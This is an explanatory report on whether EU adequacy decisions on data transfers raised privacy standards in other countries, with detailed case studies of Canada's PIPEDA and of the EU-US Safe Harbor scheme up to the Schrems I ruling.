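# Did EU data protection adequacy decisions raise privacy standards in other countries?

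## What an adequacy decision is and how to tell whether it raised a standard

An adequacy decision is a formal finding by the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, that a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for the data to flow there freely. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, from a medical file to the internet address of a phone. The Commission adopted its first decisions in July 2000 under the 1995 Data Protection Directive, and since May 2018 it has worked under the Directive's successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). As of December 2026, its decisions cover sixteen countries and territories, including Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom.

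The Commission presents adequacy decisions as a way to raise privacy standards abroad, as well as a convenience for business. A country that wants free data flows must bring its privacy law close to the EU's, so the offer of recognition should push that country's standards up. This is plausible but hard to check, because dozens of countries wrote or rewrote privacy laws in the same decades, most of them without a decision, and several recognised countries had such laws before the Commission assessed them.

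### The restriction on sending data abroad

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets a company or public body send personal data to a "third country" only if the sender meets one of a short list of conditions. A third country is any country outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Without this restriction, a company could avoid its duties by moving its files to a server abroad. The conditions also apply to onward transfers from the receiving country to another.

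An adequacy decision is the easiest condition for a sender to meet because it covers a whole country. The sender needs no special contract, regulator's permission or risk assessment of its own. Where no decision exists, senders usually use standard contractual clauses, which are terms approved by the Commission that sender and recipient both sign. Since a 2020 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, the sender must also check whether the recipient country's law, especially its surveillance law, would undermine the contract's protections. Multinational groups can instead write binding corporate rules for transfers among their own companies and have a European regulator approve them. Senders can also use approved codes of conduct and certification schemes.

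Narrow exceptions also allow transfers without these tools, for example when the person explicitly consents, when a contract cannot go ahead without the transfer, or when a legal claim requires it. They suit occasional transfers but not a company's daily ones.

Three legal scholars, Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan (2025), read all the adequacy decisions then in existence. They report in *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?* that standard clauses are the most widely used tool, but that exporters prefer an adequacy decision where one is available because each alternative gives them more compliance work. Firms in a country without a decision can therefore still receive European data, but at a higher cost, which limits the pressure the Commission can exert.

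### From first talks to a decision, and after

The European Commission chooses which countries to hold adequacy talks with. The Commission's *Exchanging and Protecting Personal Data in a Globalised World* (2017) lists four considerations for that choice: the size of the trade relationship, the volume of data flowing from the EU, whether the country is a pioneer of privacy law in its region, and the overall political relationship. On that basis, the Commission gave priority to Japan and South Korea.

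The talks cover the foreign country's law as well as the EU's, and the Commission describes them as a chance to explore convergence. Lynskey and colleagues quote the legal scholar Christopher Kuner, who writes that such discussions end in an "agreement in principle", an informal commitment by the foreign government to bring its standards into line. So if the prospect of recognition changes foreign law, much of the change should come before the formal procedure opens. Little of this stage is public, and researchers often have to use ministers' statements and regulators' opinions to work out what the Commission asked for. Saluste (2021) analysed the EU's determinations and found that both the procedure and the criteria lacked transparency.

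Once the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a draft decision and sends it to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, for a non-binding opinion. The Board's predecessor until 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, also had no binding power, but it got involved earlier and dealt directly with the foreign country. For example, it wrote to the Israeli authorities about points that needed reform. The EDPB usually sees a file after the two sides have reached a political agreement. The EU and the United States announced an agreement in principle in March 2022, the draft followed in December, and the Board gave its opinion in February 2023.

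A committee of member-state representatives then votes to accept or reject the text. Lynskey and colleagues note that it has never blocked a decision. The Commission then adopts the decision. The formal steps can go quickly. For Brazil, the Commission asked for the Board's view on 5 September 2025, received 145 pages in reply on 4 November and adopted the decision on 26 January 2026, according to Rijo's trade-press guide *Explaining data adequacy* (2026).

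After adopting an adequacy decision, the Commission must monitor the country continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If the country's protection is no longer adequate, the Commission must repeal, amend or suspend the decision as far as necessary, though not retroactively. It has never withdrawn a decision after a review. The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* explains that the European Parliament and the Council, where member-state governments sit, can ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision that exceeds the Commission's powers. The Court of Justice can annul a decision, and it did so in 2015 and 2020, both times for arrangements with the United States.

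### What the Commission must examine

Article 45 of the GDPR lists what the Commission has to weigh:

- the rule of law and respect for human rights
- the data protection rules themselves, including those on onward transfer
- government access, meaning the collection or use of the data by police, intelligence services or other public authorities
- redress, meaning a person's ability to complain of misuse and obtain a binding remedy
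- an independent regulator that functions effectively
- the country's international commitments on data protection

The country has to offer protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, a standard the Court of Justice set in 2015. Its rules can differ from European ones, but they must deliver that level of protection in law and in practice.

The regulators in the Article 29 Working Party turned the list into something closer to a checklist in their *Adequacy Referential (updated)* (2017). Under it, a foreign system should require a specific purpose for using data, limit how long data is kept, let people see, correct and delete their records, and give stronger protection to sensitive data. The foreign regulator should take no instructions and be able to open investigations on its own initiative, and assessors should also consider its staff and budget. People should be able to enforce their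 rights quickly and without prohibitive cost. A country can still qualify without some European rights, such as the right to move personal data from one service to another.

Article 45 requires redress for people "whose personal data are being transferred". It aims to protect data that leaves Europe, and a country's treatment of its own residents counts mainly as evidence of how it will treat that data. A government can therefore close a gap with an EU-data-only rule, which protects data arriving from the EU without changing the protection of other people's data.

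### The decisions in force in December 2026

Rijo lists sixteen countries and territories and one international organisation with adequacy decisions as of September 2026. Kenya still had no decision on 16 November, when McGrath and Kassait's *Joint press statement* (2026) described the two sides as still advancing towards an arrangement. The dates of the eleven oldest decisions come from the European Commission's *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decisions* (2024). Only the United Kingdom has a decision that covers data exchanged for police and criminal justice purposes.

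| Country, territory or body | Date of decision | Scope | Latest review or renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 26 July 2000 | General | January 2024 |
| Canada | 20 December 2001 | Commercial organisations under the federal private-sector privacy law | January 2024 |
| Argentina | 30 June 2003 | General | January 2024 |
| Guernsey | 21 November 2003 | General | January 2024 |
| Isle of Man | 28 April 2004 | General | January 2024 |
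| Jersey | 8 May 2008 | General | January 2024 |
| Faroe Islands | 5 March 2010 | General | January 2024 |
| Andorra | 19 October 2010 | General | January 2024 |
| Israel | 31 January 2011 | Automated processing | January 2024 |
| Uruguay | 21 August 2012 | Automated processing | January 2024 |
| New Zealand | 19 December 2012 | General | January 2024 |
| Japan | January 2019 | Businesses under the main privacy law, with supplementary rules for EU data | April 2023 |
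| United Kingdom | 28 June 2021 | General, with a separate decision for police and criminal justice | Renewed 19 December 2025 |
| South Korea | 17 December 2021 | Bodies under the general privacy law, with supplementary rules | July 2026 |
| United States | 10 July 2023 | Companies certified to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework | October 2024 |
| European Patent Organisation | 15 July 2025 | The organisation itself | None yet |
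| Brazil | 26 January 2026 | General | None yet |

Most adequacy decisions are unilateral. The EU accepts the other side's rules, but the other side doesn't have to recognise the EU's. With Japan and Brazil, recognition is mutual. Brazil adopted its own decision on the EU a day after the Commission adopted its decision on Brazil (Kanstinger 2026, *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*).

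### Why the prospect could change foreign law

The benefit to a foreign government is mostly commercial. In 2017 the European Commission called it "privileged access to the EU single market". A software firm or call centre in a recognised country can take European customers' data without the legal work that a rival in an unrecognised country must do for each client. The Commission keeps data protection rules out of trade bargaining, but says that a decision can ease trade talks or add to the value of an existing agreement.

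Some countries outside the EU, including Argentina, Colombia, Israel, Morocco, Switzerland and Uruguay, also treat countries with an EU adequacy decision as safe destinations for personal data under their own laws.

Economists have used gravity models to try to measure how much adequacy increases trade. These models predict trade between two countries from their size and the barriers between them, and economists then look for trade that the prediction doesn't explain. *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and finds that adequacy raises digital trade between the EU and the recognised country by 7 to 9 per cent relative to non-digital trade. It also finds extra trade among the recognised countries, but only when the group includes the United States, the one member whose recognition the Court has struck down.

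A companion paper, *International regulatory cooperation and services trade* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026), estimates that exports of digitally deliverable services to other recognised countries rose by around 28 per cent for Argentina and 11 per cent for Uruguay. The effect may take five years or more to develop fully.

These gains are probably too small and too slow to make a government replace its privacy law if it has no other reason to. Exporters also collect most of the benefit, while a general privacy law imposes costs on every domestic shop, bank and hospital that holds records. A government that responds only to the trade incentive should therefore prefer the cheapest change that satisfies the Commission, and a rule that covers only EU data will often be cheaper than general reform. A government that wants stronger privacy at home for its own reasons can use the same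 incentive to win over reluctant businesses, so the incentive alone does not determine which kind of change a country makes.

### Three questions and a fourth effect

Crediting an adequacy decision with raising a standard takes an answer to each of three questions:

1. Did the law change?
2. Was recognition the reason?
3. How far did the change reach?

To see whether the law changed, we compare the country's rules before it sought recognition with its rules now. Statutes, regulations, binding government orders and new powers for a regulator all count, while guidance that nobody can enforce counts for little. If the law already met the EU's standard and did not change, the decision certified the existing standard without raising it.

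Why a country made a change is the hardest thing to establish, and three kinds of evidence can help. The first is timing. A reform looks like a response to the Commission or the European regulators if parliament passed it during the talks and it addressed points they had raised. The second is what ministers and legislators said, though a minister may cite EU demands to justify a reform he wanted anyway. The third is what comparable countries did without an adequacy decision.

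Privacy laws were spreading fast among countries that had no adequacy decision, which is a reason for caution about giving the decisions much credit. The Commission's 2017 paper cites a count by the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf in which the number of countries with data privacy laws rose from 76 in mid-2011 to 109 in 2015. Over the same period the Commission recognised two new countries, Uruguay and New Zealand, and both already had privacy statutes. Some of the other governments may have hoped for recognition later, so the count does not rule out that the prospect of a decision influenced them.

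The Commission looks for countries that are already pioneers in data protection. By its own account, Japan and South Korea had recently adopted or modernised comprehensive privacy laws when it approached them. Recognised countries would therefore have stronger laws than their neighbours even if recognition had changed nothing. The GDPR itself could also have raised standards without an adequacy decision, because it binds foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Companies that already follow European rules for European customers have less reason to resist similar rules at home.

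In its 2024 review, the European Commission wrote that many of the eleven older partners, including Andorra, Canada, the Faroe Islands, New Zealand and Switzerland, had reformed their laws, "prompted amongst other by the need to ensure the continuity" of their adequacy decisions. The Commission took part in the talks and knows what the other side said, but it also has an interest in the success of its own policy. It does not say how much this need mattered compared with other motives. For any one country, recognition may turn out to be the main reason for reform or one of several, or there may be no good evidence that it was a reason at all.

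A change can reach three levels. At the lowest, the new protection covers only EU data. Israel's 2023 regulations, which created duties on accuracy, retention and deletion, at first applied only to data from the European Economic Area. At the next level, the law covers everyone's data. Canada made a small change of this kind when it extended the right to see and correct government-held records to all individuals. Previously, only citizens, permanent residents and people present in Canada had this right. At the highest level, the law is enforced in practice, as shown by investigations, orders, fines, court rulings and a regulator with the money to pursue them. A country can have a general statute for decades without reaching this level.

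Recognition might also work in a fourth way, by stopping a country from weakening a law it already has. A government that loosens its privacy rules risks losing its adequacy decision and raising costs for exporters who rely on it. This effect is hard to observe because the law stays the same. The best evidence is a bill that a government softened or dropped after a warning that it could endanger the decision. The effect also depends on whether governments believe the Commission would act, and they have some reason to doubt it because the Commission has never withdrawn a decision. The threat is most concrete for the United Kingdom, whose decisions lapse on 27 December 2031 unless the Commission renews them.

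## 1995 to 2026: Canada's privacy law, recognised in 2001 and little changed since

The 1995 Data Protection Directive required all EU member states to allow transfers of personal data to a third country only if that country protected the data adequately, with some exceptions. Canada was badly placed to meet this test because it had no general privacy law for businesses at the federal level, and only Quebec had one at the provincial level. The federal Privacy Act, in force since 1983, covered the files of government departments. A European regulator could therefore have objected when an airline or a bank sent customer records to a Canadian partner.

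Parliament filled the gap with the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which became law on 13 April 2000. It binds organisations that collect, use or disclose personal data in the course of commercial activity, and is still the federal privacy law for businesses in December 2026.

### Why Canada passed the law

The timing suggests that the Directive influenced PIPEDA. The Act followed the Directive by less than five years, and the Commission recognised it twenty months later. *International Data Transfers to and from Canada*, by the Canadian law firm McMillan, describes PIPEDA as "at least partially" a response to the Directive. But a law firm's one-line summary is weak evidence of the government's motives, and it doesn't identify any others.

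Canada also legislated partly to promote commerce at home. The Act's full title opens with the aim "to support and promote electronic commerce" by protecting personal information. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) records that ministers gave the new law the same purpose when they tried to replace PIPEDA in 2022. The reasoning is that people will buy more online if they trust companies with their details, and that would have been a reason to legislate even if Europe had never restricted transfers.

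The content of the Act also came from Canada. The Canadian Standards Association, a private standards body, had written the Act's privacy rules as a model code, which became a national standard in 1996. The Directive could most plausibly have influenced Parliament's decision to make those rules binding on companies. A government drafting mainly to satisfy Brussels would probably have copied the Directive's list of specially protected data, such as health, religion and ethnic origin, but PIPEDA has no such list.

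### What European regulators asked for in 2001

In January 2001, the EU's data protection regulators, acting as the Article 29 Working Party, compared PIPEDA with the Directive's main provisions and raised few objections to the rules themselves (*Stellungnahme 2/2001 zum Datenschutzniveau des kanadischen Personal Information and Electronic Documents Act*, 2001, the German version of their opinion). For example, they accepted the Act's list of situations in which a company may use data without the person's knowledge or consent.

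The regulators were more worried about the Act's coverage. From 1 January 2001 it bound federally regulated businesses, such as banks, airlines, broadcasters and telephone companies, and anyone who sold personal data across a provincial or national border. It began to cover health data a year later. Most other businesses had until 1 January 2004 to comply, and a province could take its local businesses out of the federal Act by passing a "substantially similar" law. Charities had to comply only when they engaged in commercial activity. The regulators asked the Commission to find out what "substantially similar" meant and whether it should assess provincial laws one by one, especially Quebec's.

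The regulators observed that PIPEDA neither defined sensitive data nor prohibited companies from collecting them. Under the Act, sensitivity depends on context, and a company "should" generally seek express consent when the data are likely to be sensitive. The regulators urged the Canadian authorities, especially the federal Privacy Commissioner, to work towards having companies routinely give sensitive data the highest level of protection.

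PIPEDA also makes a company responsible for data it hands to another firm for processing. The company must secure comparable protection "by contractual or other means". The regulators thought that a contract or other binding rules should apply whenever data left Canada, and asked the Canadian authorities to issue guidance.

The regulators asked for guidance and effort, but did not make their approval depend on any amendment to the Act. They recommended only that the Commission take the Act's limited scope and slow start into account.

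### A decision that stops where PIPEDA stops

The Commission limited its recognition to match the law's scope. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 December 2001* (2001) treats Canada as adequate only for data sent to recipients subject to PIPEDA. A European company can rely on the decision to send customer records to a Canadian retailer, but a European clinic cannot use it to send patient files to a Canadian public hospital, which falls under provincial law. In 2017 the European Commission called this a "partial" finding. Because the decision left out organisations that PIPEDA does not cover, the Commission did not have to ask Canada to extend the law to them.

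In the European Commission's *The application of Commission Decision 2002/2/EC of 20 December 2001* (2006), Commission staff reviewed how the decision was working after five years and reported no major problems. By then all three stages of PIPEDA were in force, and the Canadian government had declared the private-sector laws of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia substantially similar to it. The staff thought the criteria for substantial similarity reflected the Directive's principles.

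The staff judged the rules on sensitive data more favourably than the regulators had. They wrote that a company "has to obtain explicit consent" for such data, while the regulators had read the same rules as only recommending it. The Privacy Commissioner's 2004 guidelines on consent may explain some of the difference, but guidelines do not bind companies as a statute does.

The staff also noted that the Commissioner could not issue orders after investigating a complaint, so a complainant who wanted a binding result had to go to the Federal Court. They still concluded that Canada's protection was adequate. Seventeen years later, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) reported that under PIPEDA it still could not issue binding orders or financial penalties.

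### The amendments of 2015 and the talks after 2016

The largest update to PIPEDA since 2001 came in 2015, when Parliament tightened the conditions for valid consent and required companies to report data breaches. The reporting requirement did not take effect until 1 November 2018, after the government had written regulations for it. Companies must now notify the Privacy Commissioner and the people affected when a breach creates a real risk of significant harm. They must also keep a record of every breach for 24 months, and they can be fined for failing to report.

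The dates don't support crediting the EU with this reform, although the GDPR contains a similar duty and took effect in the same year. The Canadian Parliament acted a year before the EU adopted the GDPR. It also acted before December 2016, when the Commission amended the adequacy decision and took on a standing duty to monitor Canadian law. Canadian legislators may have followed the EU's debates on the draft GDPR, but they were under no particular pressure from the Commission at the time.

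The pressure became more regular afterwards. Canadian officials gave the Commission a first report in May 2017, covering developments since 2001, and an addendum that September when the Commission asked for more. A second report followed in November and a videoconference in February 2018. The government answered questions from the videoconference in a third report that June. These exchanges led to little legislation, and a year later the government had no new amendments to PIPEDA to report.

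Canada did make one change as a direct result of the talks, extending to all individuals the rights to see and correct government-held records. In its 2024 review, the European Commission cited this as an example of the safeguards it had negotiated to keep adequacy decisions in place.

The change is relevant to adequacy even though the 2001 decision covers only commercial recipients. A Canadian company may have to hand European data to the police or an intelligence agency, and the Commission considers government access and redress in its assessment. Canada also did more than it had to, since it could have extended the rights to Europeans alone.

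### Two failed bills and a renewal

By 2018 Canadian politicians widely accepted that PIPEDA was out of date. In February a House of Commons committee on privacy made 19 recommendations after hearing 65 witnesses, including Giovanni Buttarelli, who supervised data protection within the EU's institutions. Thirteen called for changes to the law. The four themes of the committee's report were consent, online reputation, the Commissioner's powers and the GDPR's impact. The government agreed in June that the law needed changes and began a public consultation.

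Its first bill, C-11, reached the House of Commons in November 2020 and died when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021. The second, C-27, followed in June 2022. It would have given people a right to have their data deleted and to receive an explanation of automated decisions about them. It would also have let the Privacy Commissioner issue orders and recommend penalties to a new tribunal, which could have imposed up to C$10 million or 3 per cent of a company's global revenue, whichever was higher. The bill also included an artificial intelligence statute. C-27 died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended.

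Charland and colleagues describe several origins for C-27. The government published a set of principles called the Digital Charter in 2019, and the Commissioner repeatedly called for reform in annual reports. Parliamentary committees also called for reform, partly in response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Charland and colleagues treat adequacy separately, as background, explaining that Canada would keep its status only until the EU reassessed it against the GDPR, which they expected by 2022 at the latest.

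Ministers and legislators therefore knew that Canada might lose its recognition, but neither bill passed. When C-11 died, the reassessment was due within about a year. If the government had thought Canada was likely to lose its recognition, it would have had a strong reason to finish the bill before calling an election.

In January 2024, with C-27 still before Parliament, the Commission found that Canada continued to provide adequate protection. It did not make the reform a condition of renewal. The political scientist Colin Bennett (2024), in *The ‘adequacy’ test*, pointed out that the status rested on a 23-year-old law and covered only organisations subject to that law.

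The European Commission returned to sensitive data, one of the points from 2001. It wrote that Canadian case law and the Commissioner's guidance had clarified the requirements. It recommended that Canada put some of these protections into legislation, and suggested the reform of PIPEDA as an opportunity to do so. After 23 years, the regulators' request had produced better guidance, much as they had asked, but the statute still did not define sensitive data.

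The Commission's summary of Canada's commercial privacy rules does not mention onward transfers. In 2009 Canada's Privacy Commissioner met the regulators' request for guidance by publishing guidelines on processing data across borders. Ten years later the Commissioner considered reading the law more strictly, so that a company would need a person's consent before sending their data to a processor abroad. Sookman (2019), a technology lawyer, objected in a letter to the Commissioner that a transfer purely for processing is not a disclosure. The Commissioner kept the existing guidelines, and companies still work under the clause that the regulators read in 2001.

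### The bill of 2026

On 15 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-36, its third attempt to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. The bill's Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's data (The Canadian Press, *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion*, 2026). The maximum fine would be C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, the same as in C-27.

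The stated motives are again mostly domestic. *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform* (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026) presents the bill as part of Canada's national AI strategy. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week* that ministers also wanted to stop surveillance pricing, in which companies use data about customers to charge them different prices.

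The law professor Michael Geist estimates that the bill, if passed, would not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). The government plans to have a new digital regulator enforce it instead of the Privacy Commissioner. That regulator would also oversee online safety, and the European Commission would have to assess how independent it is. In September the bill was awaiting the autumn session of Parliament (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*).

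### Quebec, which reformed without a decision

Quebec has had a privacy law for businesses since 1994, earlier than the Directive or the rest of Canada. In 2011 the Commission asked the Article 29 Working Party to assess that law, and in 2014 the Working Party advised against recognition until Quebec had improved it, as the law firm Hunton reported. The Commission has never adopted a decision on Quebec.

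In September 2021, a month after C-11 died in Ottawa, Quebec's legislature passed the reform now known as Law 25. Companies that offer technology to the public must set its privacy options to the most protective level by default. The provincial regulator can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Blakes' *Canadian Privacy Law 2023 Year in Review* (2024). The GDPR also requires privacy by default and has a 2 per cent tier of fines. As of January 2024 the regulator had published no enforcement decisions under the new provisions, so the law's effect in practice was unclear.

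The hope of recognition may have helped drive this, since the regulators had told Quebec that its law fell short. But Quebec waited seven years to act, and it had less to gain commercially than a country would. PIPEDA, the federal Act, still applies when data cross a provincial or national border, so a Quebec firm that receives European customer data can generally rely on the 2001 decision. Quebec did have a political reason to want its own recognition, because its government had challenged PIPEDA's constitutionality in 2003.

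A domestic scandal fits the timing better. In 2019 the Quebec credit-union group Desjardins disclosed that an employee had leaked the records of millions of members, and the government introduced its reform bill a year later. Most likely, the leak created the demand for a tougher law and the GDPR served as a model.

Quebec, which Europe had turned down, reformed its privacy law more thoroughly than the federal Parliament, which had Europe's approval. Perhaps a government that already has recognition and expects to keep it has less reason to put political effort into a new law. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because Quebec is a single province with its own legal tradition.

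### Verdict on Canada

Canada's privacy law changed substantially in 2000, when Parliament passed the country's first general federal privacy law for businesses. That law has changed only modestly since, and Parliament has not yet replaced it.

The wish for EU recognition was probably one of several reasons for PIPEDA, along with the wish to build trust in electronic commerce. The Directive may have hastened the decision to legislate, but PIPEDA's rules did not come from it. Among later changes, only the wider right to see and correct government records clearly came from the adequacy talks. The breach duty has no such link, and the prospect of losing recognition was not enough to get C-11 or C-27 passed.

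**How far did the change reach?** PIPEDA protects everyone's data held by businesses, whether or not it comes from Europe, which puts Canada at the middle level. Canada falls short of the highest level because its regulator can neither order a company to comply nor fine it. The Commission has accepted this lack of powers since 2006.

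## 2000 to 2020: Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield and two court annulments

The 1995 Directive put the United States in much the same position as Canada, but Congress did not respond with a general privacy law for businesses. American privacy statutes covered only particular kinds of record, such as credit reports and video rentals.

The Commission and the US Department of Commerce spent about three years looking for a way to let data flow without such a statute. In *Five Myths About Safe Harbor*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, one of the department's lawyers recalls that Barbara Wellbery, Safe Harbor's chief architect, was trying to build a "bridge" between the two systems. The department published a first draft of the scheme in November 1998 and the final text on 21 July 2000. The Commission adopted an adequacy decision for it five days later.

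### Company promises in place of a statute

Companies joined Safe Harbor voluntarily and promised to follow seven principles, which Loeb & Loeb's *Have You Had Your Annual Checkup* (2015) lists as notice, choice, onward transfer, security, data integrity, access and enforcement. A company had to tell people what it did with their data and let them refuse some uses, such as disclosure to a third party. It also had to secure the data, let people see their records, and require similar protection from any firm that processed the data on its behalf.

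To join, a company published a privacy policy containing the promise and sent the Commerce Department a letter, signed by a company officer, declaring that it complied. The department checked the paperwork and added the company to a public list. The company had to renew its declaration every year.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could then enforce the company's promise under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that publicly promised to follow the principles and then ignored them was deceiving consumers, so the FTC could act without a privacy statute. The European Commission treated the FTC as an independent regulator, a status that the US Supreme Court ended in June 2026, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*.

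Under this design, the FTC had nothing to enforce if a company never published its promise. Companies outside the FTC's authority, including banks and telephone companies, could not join, but airlines could because the Department of Transportation had similar powers over them.

People with a complaint were supposed to go to the company first, and then to an independent body the company had chosen. This could be a private dispute service or a panel of European data protection regulators. For data about employees, the company had to accept the European panel.

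From the start, Safe Harbor covered only data from the EU. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015) that the principles were "intended for use solely by US organisations" receiving European data. The US Commerce Department warned that adopting them for other purposes might be inappropriate. The text also let companies depart from the principles as far as national security, public interest or law enforcement required, an exception few people paid attention to for thirteen years.

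### What the compliance checks found

The Commission's first review, in 2002, found that many members were not open enough about what they had promised. The second, in 2004, examined a tenth of the scheme's members, who then numbered about 400, and found that fewer than half had posted policies reflecting all seven principles.

Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, checked the entire Safe Harbor list for Galexia, an Australian consultancy. Only 1,109 of the 1,597 entries were current members. He then tested companies against one principle, enforcement, which requires them to offer people an affordable and independent way to complain. Only 348 passed. Among those that failed, 209 had chosen dispute services that he considered unaffordable, one of which charged $120 to $1,200 an hour with a four-hour minimum. Another 206 companies falsely claimed on their websites to be members, and more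 than half of those claims were over a year old.

Connolly based the figure of 348 on companies' websites, which show little about how the companies treated the data. He also failed 151 companies because visitors needed a password to read the privacy policy or had to request it, and some of these may have joined Safe Harbor only to transfer their own employees' files. But the FTC could enforce only public promises, so the lack of a public policy was still a gap in protection.

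Galexia repeated the count of false claims in September 2013 and found 427. Membership had meanwhile tripled to 3,246, so the rate of false claims had fallen from about 19 to 13 per hundred members. The European Commission's *The Functioning of the Safe Harbour from the Perspective of EU Citizens* (2013) reports an estimate that over 30 per cent of members still gave no information about dispute resolution in their online policies.

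By then the Commerce Department had become stricter at the Commission's request. In 2010 it asked 18 per cent of first-time applicants to improve their policies or applications, and in 2013, up to mid-September, it asked 56 per cent. But it did not check whether companies followed their policies. As far as the Commission could tell, the department had never removed a company from the list because its own checks had found a breach.

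Complaints led to little enforcement. The private dispute bodies had not referred any cases to the FTC, and the European panel had received four complaints in thirteen years. TRUSTe, one of the largest dispute services, received 881 requests in 2010 and upheld three. Most requests to such services were about ordinary customer problems, such as forgotten passwords. The Commission did not take the small number of complaints as a sign of good compliance, since few Europeans knew that the panel existed.

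The FTC had promised to give priority to cases referred by European regulators. None arrived in the first ten years, and it brought no Safe Harbor cases until 2009. Retail & Consumer Products Law's *Recent FTC Safe Harbor Enforcement Takeaways* (2015) puts the total by August 2015 at 39, and most of those came late:

| Period | FTC cases involving Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| 2000 to 2008 | 0 |
| 2009 | 7 |
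| 2010 to 2013 | 3 (Google, Facebook and Myspace) |
| January 2014 | 12 |
| February 2014 to July 2015 | 4 |
| August 2015 | 13 |

Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified* mentions Galexia's 2008 report as a possible trigger for the FTC's first set of settlements, but describes the FTC's reasons as unclear. All six companies in that set had once been Safe Harbor members and had let their certification lapse.

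The Commission's criticism probably had more influence on the later cases. The FTC brought 29 of the 39 cases within two years of the Commission's report of November 2013. The report can't have been the only cause, because the FTC had announced a month earlier that it had opened "numerous investigations", and it had recently received a complaint from a European-based consumer advocate about a large number of violations. But Commission officials had been pressing the Commerce Department about compliance since 2012.

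Most of these cases did little for privacy. Kelley Drye's *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website* counts 36 cases over claims of membership and only three over breaches of the principles. Hunton reported that when the FTC settled with twelve companies in January 2014, it said their false claims did not necessarily mean they had broken the principles. The thirteen settlements of August 2015 carried no fines but required the companies to report to the FTC on their compliance, according to Paul Hastings' *Caveat Vendor*.

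The Google, Facebook and Myspace settlements were much more demanding. The companies had to run comprehensive privacy programmes, which were not limited to European data, and submit to outside audits for twenty years. Safe Harbor probably deserves little credit for these settlements, though. The FTC had begun checking for Safe Harbor violations in every privacy investigation, so it would probably have pursued the three companies anyway.

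### From company conduct to government surveillance

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme under which internet companies had to give the NSA the communications of chosen targets. Every company involved appeared to be a Safe Harbor member. The European Commission wrote in November that Safe Harbor had become "one of the conduits" through which US intelligence obtained data collected in Europe.

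Better enforcement against companies could not solve this problem, because American law overrode their promises and the FTC had no authority over intelligence agencies. A company could follow every Safe Harbor principle and still have to hand data to the NSA. The Commission also found that the legal safeguards against surveillance mostly protected US citizens and residents. Europeans had no way to see, correct or delete the data that the surveillance programmes held, or to challenge the collection in court.

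The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), a Washington think tank, replied that nobody had ever meant Safe Harbor to restrict national security collection, so reopening the scheme on that ground would be "misfocused". This is probably a fair account of what the negotiators intended. The Commission itself wrote that nobody could have foreseen access on this scale in 2000. But the Directive required the United States to protect the data adequately, and that test covered government access as well as how companies handled the data.

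European regulators disagreed about how to respond. German regulators warned in July 2013 that companies were probably violating the Safe Harbor principles, while the Irish regulator declined to investigate two complaints. The Commission concluded that Safe Harbor could not continue in its current form, but that revoking it would hurt member companies in the EU and the US. It chose to negotiate improvements with the US government, but a private individual's court case led to Safe Harbor's annulment before the talks had finished.

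### Schrems I and the meaning of "adequate"

Max Schrems, an Austrian, had used Facebook since 2008. His contract was with the company's Irish subsidiary, which sent users' data to servers in the United States. On 25 June 2013 he asked the Irish Data Protection Commissioner to stop those transfers, arguing that American law did not protect his data from surveillance. The Commissioner refused because he saw no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems's data and thought the European Commission's Safe Harbor decision had settled whether US protection was adequate.

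Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which found that Snowden's documents showed "significant over-reach" by the NSA and other agencies. The court thought the Commissioner should have investigated under Irish law alone. But EU law governed the transfers, so the High Court asked the Court of Justice whether an adequacy decision "absolutely bound" a national regulator or left the regulator free to investigate.

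The Court of Justice ruled on 6 October 2015 that regulators must examine such complaints with full independence. They can't overrule an adequacy decision, because only the Court of Justice can declare an EU act invalid. A regulator who finds a complaint justified must be able to take it to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. A person whose complaint is rejected must also be able to go to court. This gave anyone whose data leaves Europe a way to challenge an adequacy decision.

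The High Court had not formally asked whether Safe Harbor was valid, but the judges took up the question because Schrems's complaint depended on it. They first had to decide what "adequate" meant, since the Directive contained no definition. They reasoned as follows:

1. Article 25(6) of the Directive let the Commission recognise a country that "ensures" adequate protection through its domestic law or international commitments. It also said what the protection was for, namely people's private lives and basic rights.
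2. The article therefore gave effect to the right to data protection in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its purpose was to keep the EU's high level of protection in place after data had left.
3. The word "adequate" meant that the foreign level of protection did not have to be identical.
4. If the level could be much lower, companies could avoid EU law by processing their data abroad. So the protection had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's and effective in practice, even if the country used different means.

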